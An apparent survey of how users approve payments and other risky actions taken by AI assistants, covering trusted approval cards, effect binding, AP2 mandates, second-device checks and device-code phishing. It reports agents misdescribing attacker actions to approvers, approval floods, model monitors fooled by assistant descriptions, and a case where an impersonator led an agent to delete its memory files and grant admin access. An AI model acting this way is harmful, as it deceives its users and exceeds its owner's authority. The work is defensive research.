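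Some payments skip strong authentication because the seller triggers them under an earlier agreement, as with a subscription. Berryman (2026) argues in *An agent's purchase is not an MIT* that, under the Council's text, a purchase an AI agent makes at the customer's request doesn't count as one of these merchant-initiated transactions (MITs). Payments under a standing mandate that the customer gives directly to the merchant would still count. If Berryman is right, an assistant that books a flight can't avoid bringing the user back to a screen with the amount and the payee on this basis.

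### Consent Integrity

Weng applies the same thinking to assistants that run commands on a computer, whose approval dialogs usually show the assistant's own summary. A system has what Weng calls *Consent Integrity* if it meets four conditions for every consequential action:

1. **Truthful rendering.** A trusted program outside the assistant, the *mediator*, works out what to show from the action itself and ignores the assistant's description.
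2. **Faithfulness.** The card shows every fact that matters for security, such as where data will go or whether a deletion is permanent, even if the command obscures it.
3. **Trusted path.** The assistant can't draw on the card, cover it or answer it.
4. **Binding to execution.** No other action can run under the consent the user gave for this one.

No real system can fully meet the faithfulness condition. A hardware wallet can show a complete transaction because the transaction contains little more than a recipient and an amount. But a computer command can start a program that fetches and runs another, and no analyzer can work out the effects of every such chain.

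Weng therefore defines a weaker form that a system could achieve, which depends on the mediator's analyzer. Only the faithfulness condition changes. The card must show every relevant fact the analyzer can reliably extract, and if the analyzer can't classify an action, the card must mark it as uninspectable or high-risk. This definition allows a card that reads "This action can't be inspected", but not a reassuring card for a dangerous action.

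Weng built a prototype of the analyzer, the card and the binding in about 500 lines of code. The prototype doesn't include the trusted path or a mechanism to stop the assistant from acting without the mediator, both of which Weng assumed. Weng ran the analyzer on two public collections written by other people. From GTFOBins, a catalogue of ways to abuse ordinary Unix programs, Weng derived 1,330 commands, and the prototype let 10.0% of them pass silently. The second collection, tldr-pages, gives 28,798 example commands for normal use, and the prototype marked 87.0% of them as uninspectable.

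Both figures depend on the same list of trusted programs, which may run without a prompt if the analyzer finds nothing wrong. Every silent pass used a program on the list, and most of the uninspectable commands were marked that way only because their program wasn't on it. Adding programs to the list reduces prompts but lets more abuses through, and removing them does the reverse. Weng concludes that a mediator that only examines commands as they leave the assistant can adjust this trade-off but can't avoid it.

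Neither percentage predicts what a user would experience. The tldr-pages examples cover 6,503 tools and give obscure ones the same weight as those programmers use every day, so a list fitted to one person's habits might cause far fewer prompts. GTFOBins doesn't record how often attackers use each abuse. The 10.0% is still much more informative than the prototype's perfect score on 22 malicious cases that Weng wrote, because an earlier version had also let nothing through on its own test cases but missed common abuses.

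Payments are easier to show than commands because a developer can give the assistant a payment tool with a few fixed fields, such as amount, currency and payee, which leaves the mediator almost nothing to decode. If the assistant instead pays by clicking a button on the airline's page, the mediator sees only a click and has to work out from the page what it will buy. Developers therefore have a good reason to give assistants narrow tools for risky actions.

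### The 412-euro payment in ASU

Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill built ASU (Agent Step-Up), a system with narrow tools of this kind, to test how much each part of such a design contributes (*Approve What, Exactly?*, 2026). A *step-up* is an extra check for a risky action. They argue that an approval protects the user only if an attacker who controls the assistant can't produce it, and only if it covers exactly the action that runs. They don't claim to have invented the parts, and they credit earlier designs, including one by Microsoft.

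The central part is the *gateway*, a program on a separate computer that holds the credentials for payments, email and files. The assistant can ask the gateway to act but can't use those credentials itself. The flight payment would go through these steps:

1. The assistant sends the gateway a call to the payment tool, with the amount, the currency and the airline's account. It can add an explanation in its own words.
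2. The gateway turns the call into a description with a fixed layout. This records the tool, the values, the user, the session and an expiry time, but not the assistant's explanation. The gateway rejects calls that contain an unknown field or more than one amount.
3. The gateway computes a *digest* of the description, a short string that serves as its fingerprint. Changing 412 to 612 would produce a different digest.
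4. A policy determines whether to allow the action, refuse it or ask the user. A first payment to a recipient can trigger a question, as can an amount above a threshold. The gateway stores the description and gives the assistant only a reference number.
5. The user opens the gateway's page on their phone. The gateway's code draws the card from the stored description, so it shows the actual amount and account. The assistant's explanation sits in a closed box labeled as untrusted.
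6. The user approves with a fingerprint or PIN, and the passkey on the phone signs a challenge that commits to the digest.
7. The gateway checks the signature. When the assistant comes back with the reference number, the gateway marks the approval as used and runs the stored payment. If the assistant now submits 612 euros, the digests differ and nothing runs.

Let Δ be the description and H the hash function that produces digests. The gateway computes h = H(Δ), and the phone signs a challenge built from c = H(label, h, id, n, g). The label is fixed text, id is the reference number, n is a random number for this approval, and g is the digest of any wider permission the user has chosen to give. Since c depends on h, a signature for one payment can't approve another.

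Suppose the chat reads "Pay 412 euros to the airline", but the call that will run is for 612 euros. The card shows 612, so a user who remembers the fare can refuse. A wrong account would be harder to spot. ASU flags first payments to a recipient, but a user who has never paid this airline would see the same flag on the genuine payment.

Kodathala and colleagues analyzed the design with Tamarin, the program that X-Men also uses to search for attacks on ceremonies. They used it to prove that an action can run only if the user has already approved exactly that action. The proof rests on three assumptions: the user decides based on the card, not the assistant's explanation; nobody else can register the user's first passkey; and the page that shows the card works as designed. When the researchers dropped any one of these assumptions, Tamarin found an attack.

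The page must show the action accurately because the phone signs the challenge without displaying its meaning, so the user sees only what the page shows. The trusted base therefore includes the gateway and its page as well as the phone. The first assumption is about people, and Tamarin can't establish whether it holds.

### How the card performed in tests

Kodathala and colleagues used simple programs and language models as approvers in their tests, with no human participants. They state that their results don't measure how often people catch attacks.

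One test used AgentDojo, a collection of assistant tasks with planted attacks. In 609 combinations of a task and an attack, the assistant asked for approval of the attacker's action while describing the action the user wanted. One simulated approver compared what was on the screen with the task, and another accepted the assistant's text as true whenever it was shown. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

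| What the approver saw | Approver that compares | Approver that believes the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant's description | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Payee and amount only | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Trusted card with the assistant's explanation | 0.03 | 0.54 |
| Trusted card without the explanation | 0.03 | 0.05 |

The fall from 0.54 to 0.03 is large but nearly automatic, because the comparing approver checks the whole card against the card that the correct action would produce. No person could do this, and Kodathala and colleagues treat this approver as an upper bound. The remaining 0.03 consists of actions that the policy allowed without requiring approval, such as fetching a web page.

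The card did not help the approver who believed the assistant until the researchers removed the assistant's explanation. Designers might therefore leave the explanation off the card, but the user may have just read it in the chat.

The European pair of facts, payee and amount, did almost as well as the full card with the comparing approver. It did worse in a test with truthful descriptions and an approver programmed to overlook some differences. In that test, 20% of attacks succeeded with the pair and 6% with the full card. Payee and amount are a sensible summary of a payment, but for an email, the text and any additional recipients matter too.

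Effect binding gave the most dependable results. ASU, which uses it, stopped every scripted attack that changed an action after approval or reused an old approval, while approval without binding stopped none. This is expected, because the gateway runs only what it stored. Effect binding also doesn't depend on anyone's attention.

**Language models as approvers.** Some assistants already send approval requests to a model instead of a person, so Kodathala and colleagues had 15 recent models each judge 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests that looked slightly suspicious. The models caught 30% of the attacks when judging from the assistant's description and 98% when judging from the trusted card. One request would have sent a report to the user's boss and to a second address that the user had never mentioned. All 15 models approved it from the description but refused it when the card listed both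 recipients.

The models also refused 16% of the harmless requests when they saw the card, but none when they saw the description. Most of these refusals came from a flaw in the test, which used placeholders for the contents of messages and files. Of the 103 refusals, 88 objected to the placeholder, and without those the rate would be about 2%. Attacks with a plausible wrong value were the hardest for the models to catch, at 0.88, which suggests that an unfamiliar payment name might sometimes fool a model too.

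These results are fairly good evidence for having a model compare the card with the user's original request before the user sees the card. Fatigue doesn't affect a model, but it must be given the action that will actually run. The test was small, and attackers who knew about the checking model would try to influence it as well.

The closest evidence on how people respond to accurate prompts is discouraging. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command that the prompt displayed correctly, and Yan's participants often approved plainly worded actions they had never requested. A confirmation card for payments might work better, but nobody appears to have tested one with an assistant's payment requests.

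Moving the card to the phone made no measurable difference. A trusted card on the assistant's own machine did as well as ASU, which shows the card on the user's phone, in every AgentDojo test and in 137 of 140 comparisons on the scripted attacks. The three exceptions came from ASU's option to allow similar actions in future. But the simulated attacker never took over the machine's display, so these tests don't show whether the phone would help against an attacker who did.

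### Floods of requests

Even if every card is correct, a compromised assistant can keep asking until the user approves something, an attack called an *approval flood*. ASU limits each session to one waiting card at a time and six calls a minute, and it locks out the requester after three refusals. Against the approver that overlooks some differences, floods succeeded every time without these limits and still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time with them.

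Limiting the number of requests reduces the chance of a wrong approval but doesn't eliminate it. If an approver wrongly accepts each request with probability p, the chance of at least one mistake in n requests is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Someone who wrongly accepts one request in five would have a 99.9% chance of making at least one mistake in 30 requests, and a 49% chance in three. A stricter lockout would lower the chance further, but a user who refused one card by accident might then be unable to approve the genuine flight payment.

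Asking users less often could also help, because people pay less attention to prompts they see often. Kodathala and colleagues simulated this with an approver that grows more careless with each prompt. Asking about everything let 35% of the attacks succeed, and asking about nothing let 62% succeed. Asking only about amounts and new payees let 31% succeed, but most of those successes were actions that no longer required approval. The policies ranked differently depending on how quickly the approver was assumed to grow careless, so the simulation doesn't establish how often an assistant should ask.

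A policy that requires approval only for payments above a certain amount also needs a limit on the running total. ASU's default requires a new approval after five actions or $200 in spending within ten minutes, even if each payment is small.

### What developers get by default

Most developers get their approval system from an *agent runtime*, a software library that runs the model, calls its tools and can pause for approval. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten runtimes, including OpenAI's Agents SDK, LangGraph and Google's ADK. They ran tests on nine and examined the code of the tenth, OpenClaw.

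| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the approval cover only the action that runs? | Of eight mechanisms measured, three passed, one passed partly and four failed |
| Can an approval run an action twice? | In five mechanisms it could, if someone restored the task to an earlier state |
| Does anything limit floods within a task? | None of the seven runtimes measured had a limit |
| Can an outsider verify who approved what? | No runtime produced a signed record |

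In the four failures, the action could change between approval and execution, but only through something with access to the paused task, such as the program that resumes it, its stored history or another piece of the developer's code. A malicious web page without that access couldn't change the action. Developers can fix much of the problem by restricting that access. The audit measured only what the runtimes provide by default, and it left out proprietary products such as Claude Code and Cursor, so it doesn't show how well approvals work in those products.

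The Model Context Protocol (MCP) passed the binding test but did badly at showing the user the action. Its Python toolkit kept the details of the action on the server, where the assistant couldn't change them, and passed the server's message to the client unaltered. In one test, a payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another produced identical requests on the user's side. In the flight booking, the travel company's server could therefore use a form to ask for approval without showing the user the amount. URL mode would replace the form with a web page, but that page would also have to show the payment accurately.

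### Signed mandates for purchases

When an assistant pays for a flight, the airline and the bank need evidence of what the user approved. Google introduced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to provide that evidence. According to AP2's documentation, payment systems assume that a person is clicking "buy" on a trusted website, which isn't true when an assistant makes the purchase.

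AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two signed documents. The *Checkout Mandate* proves to the merchant that the user authorised a purchase, and the *Payment Mandate* proves to the payment companies that the user authorised the payment for it. The merchant first signs the checkout, which lists the items and their prices. Both mandates contain a digest of that signed checkout, so neither can be used for a different checkout.

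For the flight, the airline would sign a checkout for the chosen seat at 412 euros. The assistant would pass it to a *Trusted Surface*, a screen that displays the details and obtains the user's approval. AP2 does not allow a language model to handle this screen. If the price then rose to 612 euros, the digest would no longer match the checkout, and the airline would have to reject the mandate. This check covers more than the European rule does, because the digest depends on the whole checkout, not just the amount and payee.

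AP2 also allows purchases while the user is away. The user approves limits in advance, such as a direct flight on Friday for at most 450 euros, and the assistant signs the final purchase with its own key. The merchant and payment companies check that the purchase stays within the limits. The user does not see the final price before paying, so the protection depends on how well the limits are set. If Berryman's reading of the Council's text is right, European customers may still have to authenticate the payment.

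Kodathala and colleagues found that AP2's sample software rejected every attempt they made to use a mandate for something it didn't cover. They also found two weaknesses outside the signatures, both of which developers can fix. First, the sample approval card shows a payee name that the merchant chooses, while the mandate depends on a separate identifier, so two payees could look the same to the user. This is the same problem as with the airline's payment name. Second, a total budget holds only if the developer keeps track of earlier purchases.

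Signed mandates could also help settle disputes, because the merchant and payment companies can keep copies. They prove which key approved a purchase, but not that the user read the card. A careless user might therefore find it harder to dispute a payment with a valid signature. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), the card standards body EMVCo is developing a related way for companies involved in a payment to see what a consumer authorised an agent to do.

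Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, examined AP2 on a test system because they could find no complete public deployment. They conclude that valid signatures alone don't ensure that a purchase reflects what the user wanted. The signatures protect the transaction after the user approves it, but not the web pages, tool results and messages the assistant used to prepare it. If a false statement on a travel page leads the assistant to pass over the 412-euro fare and choose one for 612, the airline will sign a correct checkout for 612 euros. The card will show that price, and a user who doesn't know about the cheaper fare will have no reason to refuse.

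## Checking a request on a second device or channel

ASU shows its approval card on the user's phone, though the phone made no measurable difference in tests where the attacker never took over the computer's display. An attacker who controls the display can show a payment of 412 euros while the computer sends 612. The user then needs a *second channel*, a route that bypasses the assistant. This channel works only if neither the assistant nor anyone steering it can read messages or reply there.

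### Applying the test

Whether a channel is suitable for checking a request depends on what the assistant can access. For example, an assistant booking a flight might have access to the user's email and browser.

| Channel | Can the assistant read it? | Can the assistant answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Code by email | Yes | Yes, in the browser |
| Code by text message | Not on the phone, but yes if texts also appear in the browser | Yes, once the user types the code where the assistant can see it |
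| App on the same computer | Yes, if the assistant can see the whole desktop | Yes, if it controls the mouse and keyboard |
| App on a phone | No, unless the phone's screen or notifications also appear on the computer | No, unless a web page accepts the same approval |
| Hardware key | Most keys have no screen to read | No, because a person has to touch the key |

Emailed codes don't protect users whose assistant can access their email. An assistant following instructions planted by an attacker could request a code, enter it and delete the email, and the user might never know.

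A phone app is probably the best choice for most people, but its recovery route also has to be out of the assistant's reach. If customers can set up the app on a new phone through an emailed link, an attacker who controls an assistant with access to their email could enrol another phone.

A hardware key proves that somebody touched it. Like a passkey, it won't work on a look-alike site, but without a screen it can't show the user what the touch approves. Someone who sees the key blink during a flight booking will probably assume that the touch is for the booking.

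### What a compromised computer makes impossible

*A Complete Characterization of Secure Human-Server Communication* (Basin, Radomirović and Schläpfer, 2015) shows mathematically when a second device can help. Its model has a person, a remote server, a trusted device and a computer that the attacker controls. In the flight booking example, the assistant would be part of that computer.

The person can compare messages, combine them, pick out parts of them and make up random values, but can't encrypt anything without help. The person has no direct link to the server. Any link between the person and the device, or between the device and the server, is secure. The attacker can read and change anything that goes into or out of the computer. The table lists the links that each kind of communication requires. A route may pass through the compromised computer, because the device can encrypt and sign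 what it sends.

| Goal | Links required |
|---|---|
| The person sends any message, secret and genuine | The person can enter it into the device, and the device has a route to the server |
| The server sends any message, secret and genuine | The server has a route to the device, and the device can show the message to the person |
| Either sends any message, genuine but not secret | A route from sender to recipient, a link in either direction between person and device, and at least one link into the device and one out |
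| The person sends one of a fixed set of messages, secret and genuine | The device can show the person something and the person has a route to the server, or the first row's links |
| The server sends one of a fixed set of messages, secret and genuine | The device can show the person something and the server has a route to the person, or the person can enter something into the device and a round trip from the server passes through both |

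A secure protocol is possible with these links, but not without them unless the person and the server already share a secret. The reason is similar to the problem with the airline's one-time code. A person who can't do cryptography and has no trusted device can't tell the server from an attacker imitating it, because everything they see is the same in both cases. The server can't tell the person from an attacker either.

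One of the examples in Basin and colleagues uses a device with a small display, connected to the compromised computer. Applied to the flight payment, it works like this:

1. The user types "412 euros to the airline" into the computer, which passes the message m to the device.
2. The device displays m and a code, h(k, m). Here h is a hash function, and k is a key that only the device and the bank have.
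3. The user checks that m is what they typed and copies the code into the computer.
4. The computer sends m and the code to the bank, which calculates the code again and compares.

If the computer changes the amount to 612 before step 2, the user sees 612 on the device. If it changes the amount afterwards, the code no longer matches. The message is genuine, but the computer can still read it.

The airline's texted code travels along similar links, from the server to the phone and back through the user and the computer, but it isn't tied to any particular message. The theorems show that a secure protocol exists for those links, but not that every protocol using them is secure.

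They also assume that the person never skips a comparison. That is optimistic, since the students who copied digits from Bumpy's monitor didn't notice the rival university's name. The result is therefore most useful for ruling out designs. If an assistant controls the user's only device, better wording on the approval screen can't make up for the lack of a trusted device, although a protected chip with its own button and display might serve as one.

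### Sending the approval to a phone

A common standard for approvals on a second device is CIBA, which Fernandez, Walter and colleagues (2021), in *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow*, set out. It separates the device on which the user deals with a company from the one on which they approve. If the travel company used CIBA for the flight, the exchange would run as follows:

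1. The travel company's server sends a request to the user's identity provider, such as a bank. The request identifies the user and can include a short *binding message*.
2. The travel company displays the same message where the booking is taking place.
3. The identity provider's app displays the message on the user's phone.
4. The user compares the two and approves or refuses on the phone.
5. The identity provider gives the result to the travel company directly.

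Since the request and the answer bypass the user's browser, an assistant that controls the browser can't alter either. But the method has a weakness because the company starts the exchange. The Belgian identity service itsme requires the company to supply a user identifier, because the user hasn't yet interacted with the service. If that identifier is something like a phone number, an attacker may be able to start a booking in the victim's name at a real company. The attacker could then copy the binding message into a fake message from the assistant, and the victim would see that it matches the one in the real request. Replaying an old approval shouldn't work, because each approval belongs to one request.

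A random code in the binding message therefore shows only that the two screens belong to the same request. A description of the action is more useful because, even if an attacker copies it, the user can still see the harmful action it describes. ConnectID (2026), an Australian identity scheme, requires a readable statement of purpose in the binding message when a company asks for someone's identity details. IDEMIA's *Relying Party Integration Guide* suggests payment approvals as another use. As with trusted rendering, the identity provider should take the amount and payee from the payment itself, not from the assistant.

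*Number matching* also links two screens. When someone tries to sign in, the sign-in page shows a short number, and the user types it into an app on their phone. An attacker with a stolen password can no longer get in by sending prompts until the user taps "Yes" out of annoyance, because the user can't see the number on the attacker's screen. Each attempt has a new number, so an old one is useless. But an attacker can still pass the current number to the user through a fake page or a message.

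Number matching assumes that the user can see the real sign-in page. When an assistant signs in on a remote computer, the user may see the number only in the chat, in a message such as "Enter 47 in your airline app". An impostor can send the same message. The user should open the remote browser and read the number from the page, although a fake link to the browser would defeat this check too.

### Device-code phishing

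Criminals already exploit this weakness on a large scale through *device-code phishing*. A television or printer that is hard to sign in on can show a short code, and it gets access to its owner's account once the owner enters that code on a web page using another device. In the attack, the criminal starts the sign-in and sends the code to the victim under some pretext. When the victim enters it on the genuine page, the criminal's device gets access to the victim's account.

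Microsoft's *Storm-2372 conducts device code phishing campaign* (2025) describes attacks on governments, charities and companies since August 2024. The attackers posed as prominent people on WhatsApp, Signal and Teams, then sent invitations to online meetings in which the "meeting ID" was the sign-in code. Microsoft judged with moderate confidence that the group served Russian interests, and in July 2026 linked it to Midnight Blizzard, which the American and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

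This attack passes the test for a second channel. The victim may be using their own phone, and nobody else needs to read the screen or press the buttons. Taiwo and Dubree (2026) point out in *The New Hotness in Phishing* that the web address belongs to Microsoft and the second-factor prompts are legitimate. The victim checks everything they have learned to check, but nothing ties the code to a device they own.

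A time limit on the codes doesn't help much. They usually expire after 15 minutes, but Help Net Security's *AI-enabled device code phishing campaign exploits OAuth flow for account takeover* reports that attackers automated the process and generated codes when they needed them.

By 2026 criminals could rent the whole phishing operation. Microsoft's *Unmasking EvilTokens* (2026) calls EvilTokens one of the leading phishing services. *Two arrested in UK after Microsoft takedown of ‘Eviltokens’ AI-chatbot for cybercriminals* (Greig, 2026) reports that it cost $1,500 to join and $500 a month. Microsoft linked it to more than 12,000 compromised mailboxes at over 10,000 organisations between its launch in February and the takedown in September. Attackers could keep their access even after a password change.

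*Hackers plant rogue devices in Microsoft Entra ID across 305 organizations* (Markovic, 2026) reported in December that device-code phishing had let attackers register 468 of their own devices with the victims' organisations. The attackers keep that access even after passwords are reset.

Microsoft recommends blocking device-code sign-in wherever possible and having the sign-in prompt name the app that will get access. Naming the app is the weaker measure, because the attackers switched to the identity of a genuine Microsoft program, so the prompt would presumably have shown a reassuring name. Blocking works, but only if someone turns it on. Huntress' *We Need to Talk About Device Code Phishing* says that Microsoft released a ready-made blocking policy in 2025, yet about 25% of the customers Huntress saw paying for the necessary feature hadn't set it up. Huntress' *What is Device Code Phishing?*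 explains that even after a switch to passkeys, device-code sign-in stays available until someone blocks it separately.

Assistants could make the problem worse. One that runs in a terminal or on a remote computer may have no browser that the user can see, so it has a legitimate reason to ask the user to open a web page and enter a code. Users who often get such requests won't find a fake one unusual.

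When someone signs in on a computer with a passkey on their phone, Bluetooth can confirm that the two devices are close together. This stops an attacker in another country from relaying the sign-in, but it also prevents sign-in through an assistant's browser in a data centre. For a remote assistant, it is safer to have the user start the connection from the airline's app, as in the redesigned ceremony for the flight booking.

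### Checks the user can start

The user can ignore the link in a message, open the app from the phone's home screen and look for a matching pending request. This exposes a fake message if no such request exists, but it doesn't stop an attacker who has first created a real request, as happened in the first attempt to redesign the airline's ceremony. A missing entry is therefore stronger evidence that the message is fake than a matching entry is that it's genuine, since a match shows only that somebody made the request. The entry should show the action, the device that started it and the time, and it should expire so that nobody can revive it later.

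When a caller claims to represent the airline, the user can hang up, dial a number from an old ticket or the airline's app, and check the caller's story against the airline's records. Letting the assistant make the call makes this check unreliable. So does asking it to look up the number, because it may find a false one in text planted by an attacker. If an attacker has started a real booking, the airline will confirm that it exists, so the user should also ask who made it and what it would do.

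**Confirming a caller in the app.** Some banking apps can show whether the bank is currently on the phone with the customer. After the bank calls, the customer opens the app and checks whether it shows the call. An assistant's app could do the same for calls about a task. If the app also counts calls that customers make to the bank, an attacker can call the bank while talking to the victim, and the app will correctly report a call. The app should therefore show who called whom and why, and remove the notice when the call ends so that a later caller can't reuse it.

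An agreed code word appeals to people because it needs no equipment. Either side can ask for the word and compare the answer with the one they remember. An attacker who overhears the word can repeat it in the next call, and one who hasn't heard it can get it from the real assistant and pass it on to the user. The assistant also has to store the word somewhere, and if the model can read it, text planted by an attacker may cause the model to reveal it.

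Basin and colleagues prove that shared secrets can make up for a missing device, but only in a limited way. If a person and a server share two secrets, x and y, the person can send x to communicate y securely, even through a compromised computer. The computer then knows x, so nobody can safely reuse x. The researchers consider such protocols of marginal practical interest because people would normally read single-use secrets from a sheet, which amounts to having a trusted device.

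An answer that changes each time is better than a fixed word. *Human Computing for Handling Strong Corruptions in Authenticated Key Exchange* (Boldyreva, Chen and colleagues, 2017) presents sign-in protocols based on calculations that a person can do unaided. With these protocols, signing in on a compromised computer doesn't expose the person's past or future sessions on uncompromised ones. But this helps little if the assistant's computer is compromised every time, and many people would rather carry a card than do arithmetic to book a flight.

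### How the assistant recognises its owner

The assistant also needs to know who it is talking to, because an attacker who can pass for the user can give it orders. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks probing AI agents that used email and the chat service Discord.

In one case, a researcher changed their Discord display name to that of an agent's owner. In the existing conversation, the agent noticed because the account's permanent ID was still the researcher's. When the researcher opened a new private conversation, the agent could no longer see the earlier exchange and accepted the name. It then followed orders to delete its memory and configuration files and give the researcher administrative access. Storing the owner's permanent ID in the agent's instructions would have helped on Discord, but other services may not provide a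 reliable ID.

A researcher emailed two agents, claiming to be their owner and saying that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both agents correctly rejected the story, but they checked it by messaging the owner's Discord account and treated the reply, which said the owner was still in control, as proof. An attacker in control of the account would have given the same reply, so asking a possibly compromised account to confirm itself proves nothing. The agents were also reassured by each other's agreement, although both relied on the same account.

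When the researcher offered a photograph and answers to personal questions, one agent objected to "letting you define what counts as proof". The objection is sound, but it would leave an owner who really had lost the account with no way to recover it. The owner and the assistant need to arrange a recovery method beforehand, for instance by registering a second passkey on a device kept at home. Fixed code in the host application, not the model, should check that passkey.

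Shapira and colleagues ran an exploratory study of a few agents with unusually broad powers, so it can't show how often such failures occur. Newer models may also be harder to fool.

### Delay, lost devices and access

Every check on a second device makes the assistant wait for the user. If the request arrives while the user is asleep, the 412-euro fare may be gone by morning. The second device, like the trusted path, is therefore best kept for risky requests, such as a new payee, a large payment or a change to the account's security.

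People also lose phones, and an account is often only as secure as the procedure for replacing them. A second registered device is a safer way to recover the account than an emailed link, if the assistant has no access to that device. A printed list of single-use codes is also safer, provided the user hasn't stored a photo of it where the assistant can find it. Many people will put off setting up either one.

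For a blind user, comparing messages on two devices may mean listening to one, remembering it and then listening to the other. Short numbers are manageable, but long account numbers are tiring and easy to confuse. Others in the room may hear the numbers unless the user wears headphones or reads braille. A coloured border or logo helps only if the device also announces it. It would be easier for the user if the phone read out the payee and amount once, using its built-in screen reader, and then accepted a fingerprint.

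Some blind people also use an AI assistant to describe what's on a screen. If the assistant booking the flight also reads out the approval on the phone, the phone is no longer a second channel. An attacker steering the assistant could make it read out 412 euros when the screen shows 612. The description has to come from separate software that the assistant can't influence.

Someone who has only a smart speaker is in the hardest position, because the speaker is both the assistant and the possibly compromised computer. A phone call to a landline in the same room isn't clearly a separate channel, since the speaker can pick up the call and might be able to imitate the user's voice. A card of single-use words, in print or braille, could serve as the trusted device. Each word would have to stand for a particular decision, such as paying a known airline up to a set amount, because a word that only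 meant "yes" would approve whatever the speaker had sent. Someone with neither a card nor a phone should probably not let the speaker pay new recipients.
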